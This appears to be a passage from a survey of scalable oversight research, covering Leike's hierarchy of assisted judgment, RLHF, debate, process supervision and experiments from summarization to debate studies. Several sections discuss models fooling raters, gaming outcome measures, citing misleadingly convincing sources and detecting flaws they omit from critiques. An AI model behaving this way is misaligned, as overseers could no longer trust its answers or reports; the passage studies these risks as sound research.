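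In the discussion of his *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike wrote that RLHF alone should suffice for a first automated researcher if unaided people could reliably reject bad proposals, but that they probably could not. Rejecting some good proposals would matter much less, because developers could use more computing power to generate others. He was optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them.

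### An assistant points and a person confirms

Leike's main example in the talk was a language model that writes an entire codebase. People are not good at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model flags a particular line and gives an input that makes it fail, a programmer can check that far more easily than find the bug unaided.

He built his levels of tasks on this idea:

| Level | Who can judge the work reliably | Code | Alignment research |
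|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People alone | A single bug report | Research that people can check unaided |
| 2 | People with an assistant that learned only level-one tasks | A large codebase, with a model that looks for bugs | Research with no flaw that people could confirm once someone pointed it out |
| 3 | People with a level-two assistant | A codebase whose bugs show up only in complicated test cases, which themselves need checking | Research that no sound level-two research refutes |

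Leike thought it very plausible that many tasks lie outside every level of the hierarchy. But research inside the hierarchy might still produce an alignment method that works on those tasks, much as mathematicians can prove things about problems they cannot solve.

A programmer can confirm that a bug reported by an assistant is real, but if the assistant reports nothing, the code may still have bugs. Leike acknowledged this limit when he said that people could fully judge the codebase if the assistant were perfect at finding bugs.

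Casper and colleagues divide the limits of human raters into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They count haste and inattention as tractable. Companies often pay raters per example, which rewards speed over care, and people in such jobs increasingly hand the work to a chatbot. Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental limit that people judge hard tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time, that AI systems can mislead them, and that there is a trade-off between the cost and the quality of feedback.

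Leike largely agreed about plain RLHF, and OpenAI had warned that models might learn to tell raters what they want to hear. The main disagreement is about whether assistance removes these limits, since a critique can mislead people just as an answer can. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes a blunt objection that RLHF, debate and related methods all reward claims that people find convincing and palatable, whether or not they are true. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* answered that this is obviously a danger when evaluations are short. The commenter argued that when evaluations are long and well-informed critics point out holes, doing good work soon becomes easier than fooling people, though how soon depends on the kind of work.

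Honest critics can also fail to refute false claims in a debate. It is easy to claim that a large number is prime, and fast statistical tests can make a system almost certain whether the claim is true. But to refute a false claim, the critic has to find a divisor, which can be much harder. Leike replied that people can learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as evidence. If a model has only an intuition it cannot support, the assistant can point out the missing evidence and people can reject the work, whether or not the intuition was right.

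This rule is safe, but even if Leike's reply succeeds, it limits assisted judgment to hard tasks for which a model can give its reasons. Leike discussed a hypothetical system that predicts very well how a drug will affect the body but cannot explain why. Even people with an equally capable assistant could not tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. He conceded that recursive reward modeling would not work well in this case unless there was enough safety margin to learn from real outcomes.

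### From easy judgments to harder ones

At level two, people can check every bug the assistant reports. From level three on, they rely on an assistant whose work they could judge only with another assistant's help, which is why Leike worried about knowing when to trust the assistant.

Leike's partial answer was to avoid relying on generalisation. Reward models learn from the answers that people compare, then score many answers that people never see. Leike considered this generalisation fairly safe because developers choose the comparisons at random from the same pool of tasks. He wanted to select hard tasks at random too, including after deployment, so that every task would have some chance of a full evaluation, in which people check each assistant's contribution separately and then the whole. A model that cannot predict which tasks people will check has an incentive to do all of them well,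 provided that people get the full evaluation right.

In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described the opposite extreme as collecting a lot of human feedback and hoping for the best.

Leike also pointed out that people already judge work they could not do themselves. To allocate resources, the head of a company has to know roughly how well everyone else is doing. But he guessed that people do this worse at higher levels, and he was not sure that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. The comparison gives some support to the idea that judgment can be built up in levels, but less to the idea that it stays reliable.

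### Knowledge that the model already has

Leike wrote that a few years earlier, the likely path to AGI had seemed to be agents that learned from scratch in games, and that such agents would have known little about human values. Language models instead come "preloaded" with much of humanity's knowledge, including detailed knowledge of what people prefer. If so, raters mostly need to elicit this knowledge rather than teach it.

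Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, accepted much of this in his comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal. He was bothered that nobody knew where in the network GPT-3's medical knowledge was, or how to make the model use it instead of its other habits. He was more hopeful about work that located the knowledge than about applying outside pressure to a "solid black box" until it thought more about healthcare. He wrote that everyone would die if AI systems were still this opaque when they became superhuman.

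His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and called research on making language models transparent the most valuable kind of standard machine-learning research. He thought a focus on useful tasks was less likely to lead to important insights, although after talking to Cotra he accepted that his alternative had problems too. Cotra was interested in transparency but doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would scale to models with concepts that people lack. She liked the problem of making judges harder to fool because it was concrete and researchers could easily tell whether they had made progress.

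Leike hoped to measure how much a model leaves out of its critiques. Researchers train a model to classify answers as flawed or sound, then compare its accuracy with how well its written critiques expose the same flaws. He called the difference the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would mean the model can detect flaws that it does not report. The first measurements encouraged him because the gap was small, but he was concerned that it did not shrink in larger models.

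If base models already hold the knowledge, RLHF may not be the only way to bring it out. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, "works nearly as well". He expected simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties because consequences are hard to evaluate, and he developed it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 to get to methods such as debate. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical. RLHF showed that it could be done, and debate and recursive reward modeling build directly on it.

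Christiano considered both plausible for mildly superhuman systems. He admitted in the comments that he had been too optimistic about the pace. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but was off by about two orders of magnitude.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, didn't see how anyone could call RLHF unimportant two months after the release of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had brought around $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that he had seen OpenAI's models compared directly with and without RLHF, and that the differences were real but modest. He thought the interface, the ease of access and the progress in the underlying model mattered much more, and that training on good example dialogues would have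 had a very similar effect to RLHF.

Habryka doubted this, because such dialogues would be painful to write and would give developers less control over what the chatbot refused to say. A few weeks later he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which had become known for its hostile replies. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The counterargument was that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways older models without RLHF did not.

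Neither example isolates the effect of RLHF. The base model and the interface had both changed since GPT-3, and nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Christiano's direct comparisons are better evidence about ordinary requests, but weak evidence about how well a chatbot behaves when users try to provoke it. People can write good examples of everyday conversation for a model to imitate, so even if Christiano was right about chatbots, RLHF could matter more on tasks where nobody can write a good example.

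### Judging the steps instead of the result

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise how a system reasons rather than how its answers turn out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can break the question into small judgments, such as whether a study included people like them, whether it was a randomised trial, and whether it has glaring flaws. A person can check each judgment, and developers can train a model on it.

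Ought was concerned with hard tasks, such as thirty-year forecasts, policy decisions and alignment research. It argued that outcome data for these is hard or impossible to get, so training on outcomes will favour tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos. Stuhlmüller and Byun also feared that a capable system trained on outcomes would eventually learn to game the way they were measured. They thought people could supervise a task only if it breaks down into steps that make sense on their own. Leike saw a different limit, but the two approaches overlap. In one of Ought's examples, an AI business adviser learns from decisions that look good to a person in advance, after the person has checked them thoroughly with AI tools. Leike wanted to judge research directions in much the same way.

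The weakness of supervising steps is that training a whole system on its final results nearly always does better by any single measure. Ought acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems built from separate, meaningful steps had lost to systems trained end to end, and that OpenAI and DeepMind had better tools for training on outcomes. It thought the winner was still "up in the air". It hoped that people maintaining systems built on understandable steps would reject changes that made them less understandable. A commenter asked why they would keep that rule under strong pressure to improve results. Ought's argument gives developers a good reason to supervise steps where no outcome is available, but very little reason to do so where a program can check the answer.

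### Which premises experiments could test

The claim that an assistant's criticism makes people more accurate is the easiest of these to test. Leike proposed testing this with planted flaws, and he wanted the model that plants them to be as strong as the assistant so that the assistant could recognise them. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that survive long training against the same judges, so researchers also need to train models on assisted judgments and check which flaws the judges miss.

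Researchers can test whether training on easy judgments carries over to harder ones, provided that the best experts can still mark the results and contribute nothing to the training. Nobody can mark the results of tasks that are too hard for those experts. Yudkowsky saw value in such tests, with easily fooled people as judges and people who are harder to fool as a check. He added that researchers must not make too many attempts, and that the system must not anticipate the second group.

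Researchers can also test whether a model already has the knowledge by measuring the gap between what it can detect and what it reports, or how little training it needs to improve its answers.

Whether judging is easier than doing depends on the field, so no single experiment can show that it is easier in general. In mathematics and programming, researchers can compare people's judgments with known answers. In alignment research, they may not learn whether a proposal works until someone tries it on a system powerful enough to make failure dangerous. Until then, they rely mostly on one another's opinions, which differ widely on conceptual work.

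## Experiments that trained on human preferences, from summaries to web research

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained language models on human preferences for tasks ranging from summarising a Reddit post to summarising a whole novel. People generally preferred these models to models trained only to imitate examples. But none of the seven projects described here compared its model with experts on work that takes an expert to judge. The model's summaries of novels, the longest task, were on average much worse than people's.

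### Tasks that a careful reader can judge

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments), or about 35 words. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Contractors read each post and compared two summaries of it without AI help.

In an earlier OpenAI summarization project, raters liked summaries that copied heavily from the text, and the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. So Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Raters also had to write down how they understood a summary before they saw the post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a sample of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77%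 of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Raters preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate those users, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences reached about 65%, even after a correction for the greater length of its summaries.

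Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) remarked in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that the summaries Reddit users write are often not good. Cotra (2021) took the result to mean that the model had done better than the people who wrote the reference summaries, but had not gone beyond what the raters could judge. That seems right, since anyone who has read a short post can usually see whether a summary misses its point.

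Human reference summaries can be weak. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the highlights the news site had published with it. The researchers suspected a mistake and checked 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, the rater strongly preferred the opening sentences, mostly with good reason, because 13 of those 20 sets of highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

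Some comparisons were hard even with Reddit posts. In one post, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Four raters chose a summary that the researchers considered inaccurate because it said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. Three chose an accurate summary that missed most of what the post was about. The researchers had picked this example for its difficulty, but it shows that raters can favour the less accurate text even when they have everything they need to check it.

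Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early reward model, letting each move further from its starting point than the last. Raters liked the summaries better at first and then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. The raters were fairly reliable on these tasks, so the failure came from the reward model. Its accuracy improved slowly, by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the number of comparisons and about 1.8 with each doubling of the model's size.

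InstructGPT extended the method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The preference for InstructGPT held for customers whose requests were not used in training, and among new raters who had supplied no training data.

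All of these comparisons were between models, so they don't show whether InstructGPT wrote better than an ordinary person. The raters had no AI help. They were generally told to skip anything they lacked the expertise to evaluate, which kept most expert work out of the data.

Testing the first expectation requires evidence of accuracy as well as new raters' approval. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising a document, raters found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. The results are less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. An automatic grader counted 25% of GPT-3's answers and 69% of InstructGPT's as both true and informative, but two of the benchmark's creators pointed out that these grades overstated the gain. Human graders still found an improvement, which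 Ouyang and colleagues call small but significant.

Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that InstructGPT hedged so much partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It also went along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories that it attributed to "some experts". Any rater could have marked these answers down, but few of the training prompts had contained a false premise.

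Some results also suggested that training on easy comparisons could carry over to tasks that raters had barely touched. Over 96% of the data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet InstructGPT could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog and explain what a short program did. Ouyang and colleagues saw this as a sign that alignment might extend to requests nobody had supervised. But they chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior and did not measure how often the model succeeded. When they asked for the same story in Swedish, the model wrote mostly in English. GPT-3 could also do such tasks with careful prompting, so the training seems to have brought out an existing ability more than it added a new one.

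Anthropic's early work on dialogue used a similar division of labour. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how crowdworkers saw two replies to the same prompt and chose the more helpful one. Separately, they tried to provoke harmful replies and labelled which of two was more harmless. Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model and the dialogue model about once a week on fresh comparisons, so that raters kept seeing the current model's mistakes. They also had freelance writers compose exemplary dialogues, and raters preferred the AI system's replies to the writers' 57% of the time. Raters could make this comparison without help, but they could easily miss small factual mistakes, as with the answer about "gaol".

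Bai and colleagues also found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times as much divergence, which moves the model's output further from the text on which developers can trust the reward model.

### Losses on standard benchmarks

Training made InstructGPT more helpful, according to raters, but worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reduced this decline by also training the model to predict text from GPT-3's training data during reinforcement learning. They used eight such examples for every answer that the reward model scored. The table gives the largest models' scores when the prompt included worked examples.

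| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The first two scores measure how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer, and the translation score works similarly. A wordier answer can therefore score lower and still be correct, so some of the fall may reflect a change of style. HellaSwag is multiple choice, so style matters less there, and its score also fell less.

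Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the benchmark scores and hardly changed how much raters liked the model, so OpenAI did not have to give up helpfulness. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it lowered the reward considerably.

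The repair was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the RLHF model 13.1 and the repaired model 15.2. A model trained on demonstrations alone scored 15.8, so preference training was probably not the main cause of the loss.

The "alignment tax", as Ouyang and colleagues call such losses, also did not appear everywhere. Bai and colleagues report that their training improved performance on almost all the language benchmarks they used, and that it combined well with training for specialised skills such as Python programming. Perhaps the losses came from particular choices of model and data. Either way, they are a reason to test a preference-trained model on tasks its raters never saw, since a model can please raters more while doing worse at reading comprehension.

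### Answers that come with evidence

A rater would normally have to look things up to judge a factual answer. In 2021 and 2022, several projects had the model do this research and show its evidence.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), answers a question and attaches a quotation. Software checks that the quotation appears word for word in the source. People then judge whether it supports the answer, and their judgments are used to train the reward model. Raters can do this without knowing the subject, because they only need to compare a short passage with a claim.

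People judged GopherCite's answers to be good and well supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions from Google users, and 67% of the time on questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The reward model also lets the system abstain. When it declined to answer the third of the questions on which it was least confident, the figures rose to 90% and 80%, close to those for answers written by people.

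But a quotation can support a false claim, because the source may be mistaken or the passage may mean something else in context. DeepMind's researchers called the method just one tool towards trustworthy systems.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can write a search query, receive a fragment of a web page from Google and use it to write a reply. The interface can show people the same fragment as support for the reply. On factual questions, the evidence supported the reply 78% of the time. Raters also judged whether Sparrow broke particular rules, such as one against giving medical advice. Judging this is easier than deciding whether a reply is good overall. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

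Neither result measures how often Sparrow's factual replies were true. A reply counts as supported if it agrees with the page the search returned, and a rater who sees only one fragment cannot tell whether other web pages contradict it.

*WebGPT* (2021) went further, because the system had to research questions on the web, deciding what to look for and when to stop. OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. Contractors first showed how to use it to answer questions, mostly from Explain Like I'm Five, and the model learned to imitate their searches, clicks and choice of quotations. It then wrote an answer of a paragraph or more, citing the passages it had collected. Raters also compared pairs of answers with their references, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model.

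The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one, without reinforcement learning. Raters preferred these answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the most popular answer on Reddit 69% of the time.

The contractors had practised the task and used the same browser, so the 56% is a comparison with trained people. The lead is narrow, but the task involves several steps of research, and the model had first learned by imitating these same contractors. They were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, however, so the experiment does not show whether a physicist would have preferred the model's explanations of physics.

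Raters relied mainly on references that the model had chosen. OpenAI asked them to judge whether the references supported each claim, without doing their own research. This made the task manageable, but it also rewarded the model for choosing the sources that raters would find most convincing. A more capable system could support a wrong answer with several genuine quotations and leave out the ones that contradict it. The researchers recognized this risk and suggested that a second model could argue against the answer, as in a debate.

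### Books that the raters never read

Wu and colleagues came closest to the recursive methods that OpenAI hoped would extend human judgment to hard tasks. They trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A rater took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as each of the small tasks that raters did instead.

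The method works from the bottom up:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. It tries to cut at natural breaks, such as blank lines and chapter boundaries, and an average book yields about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage. Raters read the passage and choose the better of two summaries, or write one themselves.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into a new text, and the model summarises that. Raters compare two of the results with the joined summaries, without going back to the book.
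4. The process repeats on the new summaries, up to eight at a time, until one summary covers the whole book. This usually takes two more rounds.

At every stage, the model's input also includes some summaries of earlier parts of the story as context. The same model does all the summarising because every stage involves the same kind of work.

From the third step on, people depend on an AI system's account of a text they have not read. Wu and colleagues say their method can count as a form of recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help people judge the higher ones. It is a simple form, since the raters had to take the lower summaries as given. They could tell whether a new summary was faithful to the lower ones but had nothing to check the lower ones against, whereas a programmer can check a bug that an assistant reports.

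Only the final test required people to read whole books. Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two raters read each book, wrote a summary of it, and scored the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Of the best model's summaries, just over 5% received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores as well, but averaged significantly higher. The model's summaries occasionally matched those of a trained person who had read the book, but were usually much worse.

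The model's typical failures were in connecting the parts of a story. It confused characters, missed the main point, and produced lists of events. Its summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* scored 2 and has a character called Mo die in a crash and later attend a wedding. In the novel, the narrator, Finn, dies in the crash and watches over her family as a ghost.

Cutting up the text caused some of these mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the passage alone does not make this clear, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Some information, such as a clue in a mystery or a resentment that builds up in small details, also gets lost because no single passage makes it look important. Wu and colleagues thought letting raters consult the original text might have helped, but their models could take in only short texts,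 and the change would have complicated both the software and the raters' work.

One version of the model learned only from the opening part of each book, meaning the first 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that joins them. It did about as well on whole books as versions trained at every level. This is encouraging for generalisation, because the model could apply what it had learned on short stretches to the entire book. But it is also the most awkward result for the recursive idea, because the extra judgments at the upper levels, where people had the most AI help, brought no measurable improvement. The last model trained at every level was even noticeably worse than the one before it.

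Wu and colleagues could not explain this. Raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the training signal probably got noisier towards the top. The researchers had also done little tuning of their largest models because of the cost, and could not rule out a bug. The result is therefore weak evidence against recursive methods in general, but it does show that errors at the bottom can make the judgments above them less reliable.

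The same project provides a fairer test of Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. Most of these experiments gave the preference-trained model more human data than the imitator, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the extra data made the difference. Wu and colleagues compared the two on single passages that a person could read in a few minutes, using equal numbers of human examples from the same raters. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it was clearly better than a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect. So Christiano's view held when there was little data, but preference training did better once the model was already fairly good.

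### How far up the scale training had gone

Most of the work up to 2022 used tasks whose answers any careful person could judge. For answers that were harder to judge, projects gave people material to read that an AI system had found or written.

| Task | Who can judge the output | AI help for raters | People the model was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Any careful reader | None | Reddit users | Better |
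| Customers' requests (InstructGPT) | Any careful reader, with expert tasks mostly skipped | None | Nobody | – |
| Dialogue (Anthropic) | Any careful reader, except for small factual errors | None | Freelance writers | Slightly better |
| Quoted answers (GopherCite) | A reader who has the quotation | A quotation that the model chose | People answering similar questions | Close |
| Web research (WebGPT) | A reader who has the references | References that the model chose | Trained contractors; Reddit users | Slightly better; better |
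| Whole books | Anyone with 12 hours to read the book | The model's summaries of smaller parts | Raters who had read the book | Much worse on average |

Summarizing a book looks like the hardest of these tasks, and the difficulty lies in the time it takes to read the book. Someone who has read it can judge the summary without special training, which is why Wu and colleagues could check their results. Other tasks are hard because only an expert can judge them, and more hours of reading may not help a rater who lacks the background. Wu and colleagues named both kinds of difficulty in their introduction and tested the first.

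AI gave raters some help in these projects, but the help always came from the system they were judging. GopherCite, Sparrow and WebGPT supplied evidence for their own answers, and the book summariser supplied the text that raters used to judge its later work. None of the seven projects gave raters a separate model to look for flaws, such as the critique writers that OpenAI was testing in 2022. None trained the same model twice, once on assisted ratings and once on unassisted ones, so nobody could say how much the help had improved the finished model.

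## Experiments in which AI systems helped human judges

In experiments between 2022 and 2024, AI help usually made people better judges. The gains were clearest for people who were short of time or could not see a document, and there is less evidence for people who lacked expertise. Seven studies tested some form of help on human judges, although in three of them other people played all or part of the AI's role. Two more used weaker AI models in place of human judges. Researchers did not then train the judged model on the improved judgments in any of the nine studies.

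### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked raters at OpenAI to list the flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated they were, and could adopt any of them with a click.

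Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took hardly any longer. Without critiques, raters found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's summaries, and the average score for all the summaries was 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found at least one flaw in 78%, and the average fell to 4.9.

These figures could simply reflect raters accepting whatever the model suggested. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. The writers later marked whether raters had found it. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with critiques, so they missed more than half of the flaws even with help. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted raters' criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted raters', so assisted raters found more flaws without raising many more false alarms.

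The task was not very hard, since raters needed at most about ten minutes and had the whole passage in front of them. The critiques therefore mostly made them more careful. OpenAI had trained the critic to imitate critiques written by people from the same pool of raters, without using reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues thought the critic was unlikely to produce a critique that no rater would have written.

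In RLHF, raters compare two answers, which is also a different task from listing flaws. The researchers first tried to measure AI help on comparison tasks, but found that version harder to work with.

Raters found fewer flaws in larger models' summaries, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. That ability did not clearly catch up with their ability to detect flaws, a gap that worried Leike. To measure the gap, an experiment compared two ways of choosing between two summaries by the same model. One used the model's private estimate of whether each summary was flawed. The other used the model's written critiques, with people judging how serious the criticisms were. Choosing by the private estimate yielded better summaries.

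Part of the gap may be harmless. For example, a model can learn to recognise a careless writer's style without being able to identify what is wrong with a particular summary. On addition problems and multiple-choice reading questions, choosing by critique worked better than choosing by the private estimate, so how much a model detects but omits from its critiques seems to depend on the task.

### A chat assistant for people who lack the knowledge

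*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of Cotra's sandwiching proposal, a simplified version run at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions after chatting freely with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark based on school, university and professional exams, and many required specialist knowledge that the participants did not have. Others came from QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about texts of about 5,000 words. These texts would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. The assistant received the full text.

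| | Exam questions | Long texts, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, using the best of 20 attempts to reason step by step | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| People with the assistant, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant did better than the assistant alone, so they were doing more than approving its answers. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that an early mistake would not carry over. For the long texts, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

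Participants' confidence increased more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the votes, the group was almost certain of its answer to 84 of the 100 questions, and about one in five of those answers was wrong. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little about the subject to doubt it.

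The results come from only four people per task. Each task began with five participants, but the researchers dropped one from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, reasoning that sandwiching needs people who lack something the assistant can supply. That is fair, but it makes it harder to see when help fails. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a judge of an unsolved problem could not do. This feedback let them find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked, but it made little difference, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

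Even so, the results on the exam questions are the best evidence from this period that a chat assistant can help people with questions they lack the knowledge to answer.

### Debates about a story

The early debate experiments used people instead of AI debaters, because the models of the time argued poorly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired experienced writers to read QuALITY texts, mostly science fiction stories, and argue for the right or the wrong answer to a question. Writers supported each argument with short quotations. They earned ten cents each time a judge accepted their argument for a right answer and fifty cents each time a judge accepted one for a wrong answer.

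Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised that range to 72% to 74%. When judges also had arguments, the range was 68% to 72%, no better than with the quotations alone. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

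Arguments may have failed to help judges in the earlier experiment because the writers had not answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes, and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. The debates still made no measurable difference to accuracy. Judges were right 75% of the time without arguments and 72% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments. Those who read the debates were also more often confident in a wrong answer.

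Debate did better once researchers gave judges no direct access to the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited members of New York University's debate team to read the story and argue for opposite answers. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a model argues persuasively for an answer that the rater cannot check. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months into the study, when the mix of participants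 had changed.

Judges did worse with advisers than with debaters, even though advisers revealed more of the story (about 5.8% of the text, compared with 3.5%). Debate therefore seems to do more than deliver evidence, since an opponent can point out what the other side has left out. In about half of the mistakes made after a consultation, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

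When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultation. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultation. GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. They were right more often when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), whereas dishonest human advisers fooled them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues expected debate to become more useful as models became more persuasive.

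Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between AI models helped human judges choose the correct answer. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultation and 60% when they saw only the question and the answers.

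| Who argued | What judges could see of the story | Accuracy without arguments | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers, one round (April 2022) | All of it, for 90 seconds | 72–74% | – | 68–72% |
| Hired writers, two rounds (October 2022) | All of it, for five minutes | 75% | – | 72% |
| Skilled human debaters (2023) | Quotations only | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Quotations only | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
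| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges' confidence in the newest experiment was also a useful guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their judgments, and 94% of those were correct. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to their accuracy.

Khan and colleagues collected about 6,500 judgments in more than a thousand hours. Each judgment took an average of at least nine minutes, a large fraction of the time it takes to read the story. Debate would save much more time if the evidence were a whole scientific literature, but it is an open question whether it would work as well there.

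Debate helped only the judges who could not read the story. The experiments also differed in the debaters' skill and the time judges had, among other things, so hiding the story may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, the difference is a good reason to ask what kind of ignorance these experiments tested.

### What a hidden story leaves out

Hiding a story from the judges works well as an experimental design. Because the stories are fiction, judges are unlikely to know the answers in advance. Careful readers agree on the right answers, so researchers can score every judgment. Anyone can become an expert on a story in half an hour, so experts are cheap to hire. Researchers can also give judges the text to measure how well fully informed judges do.

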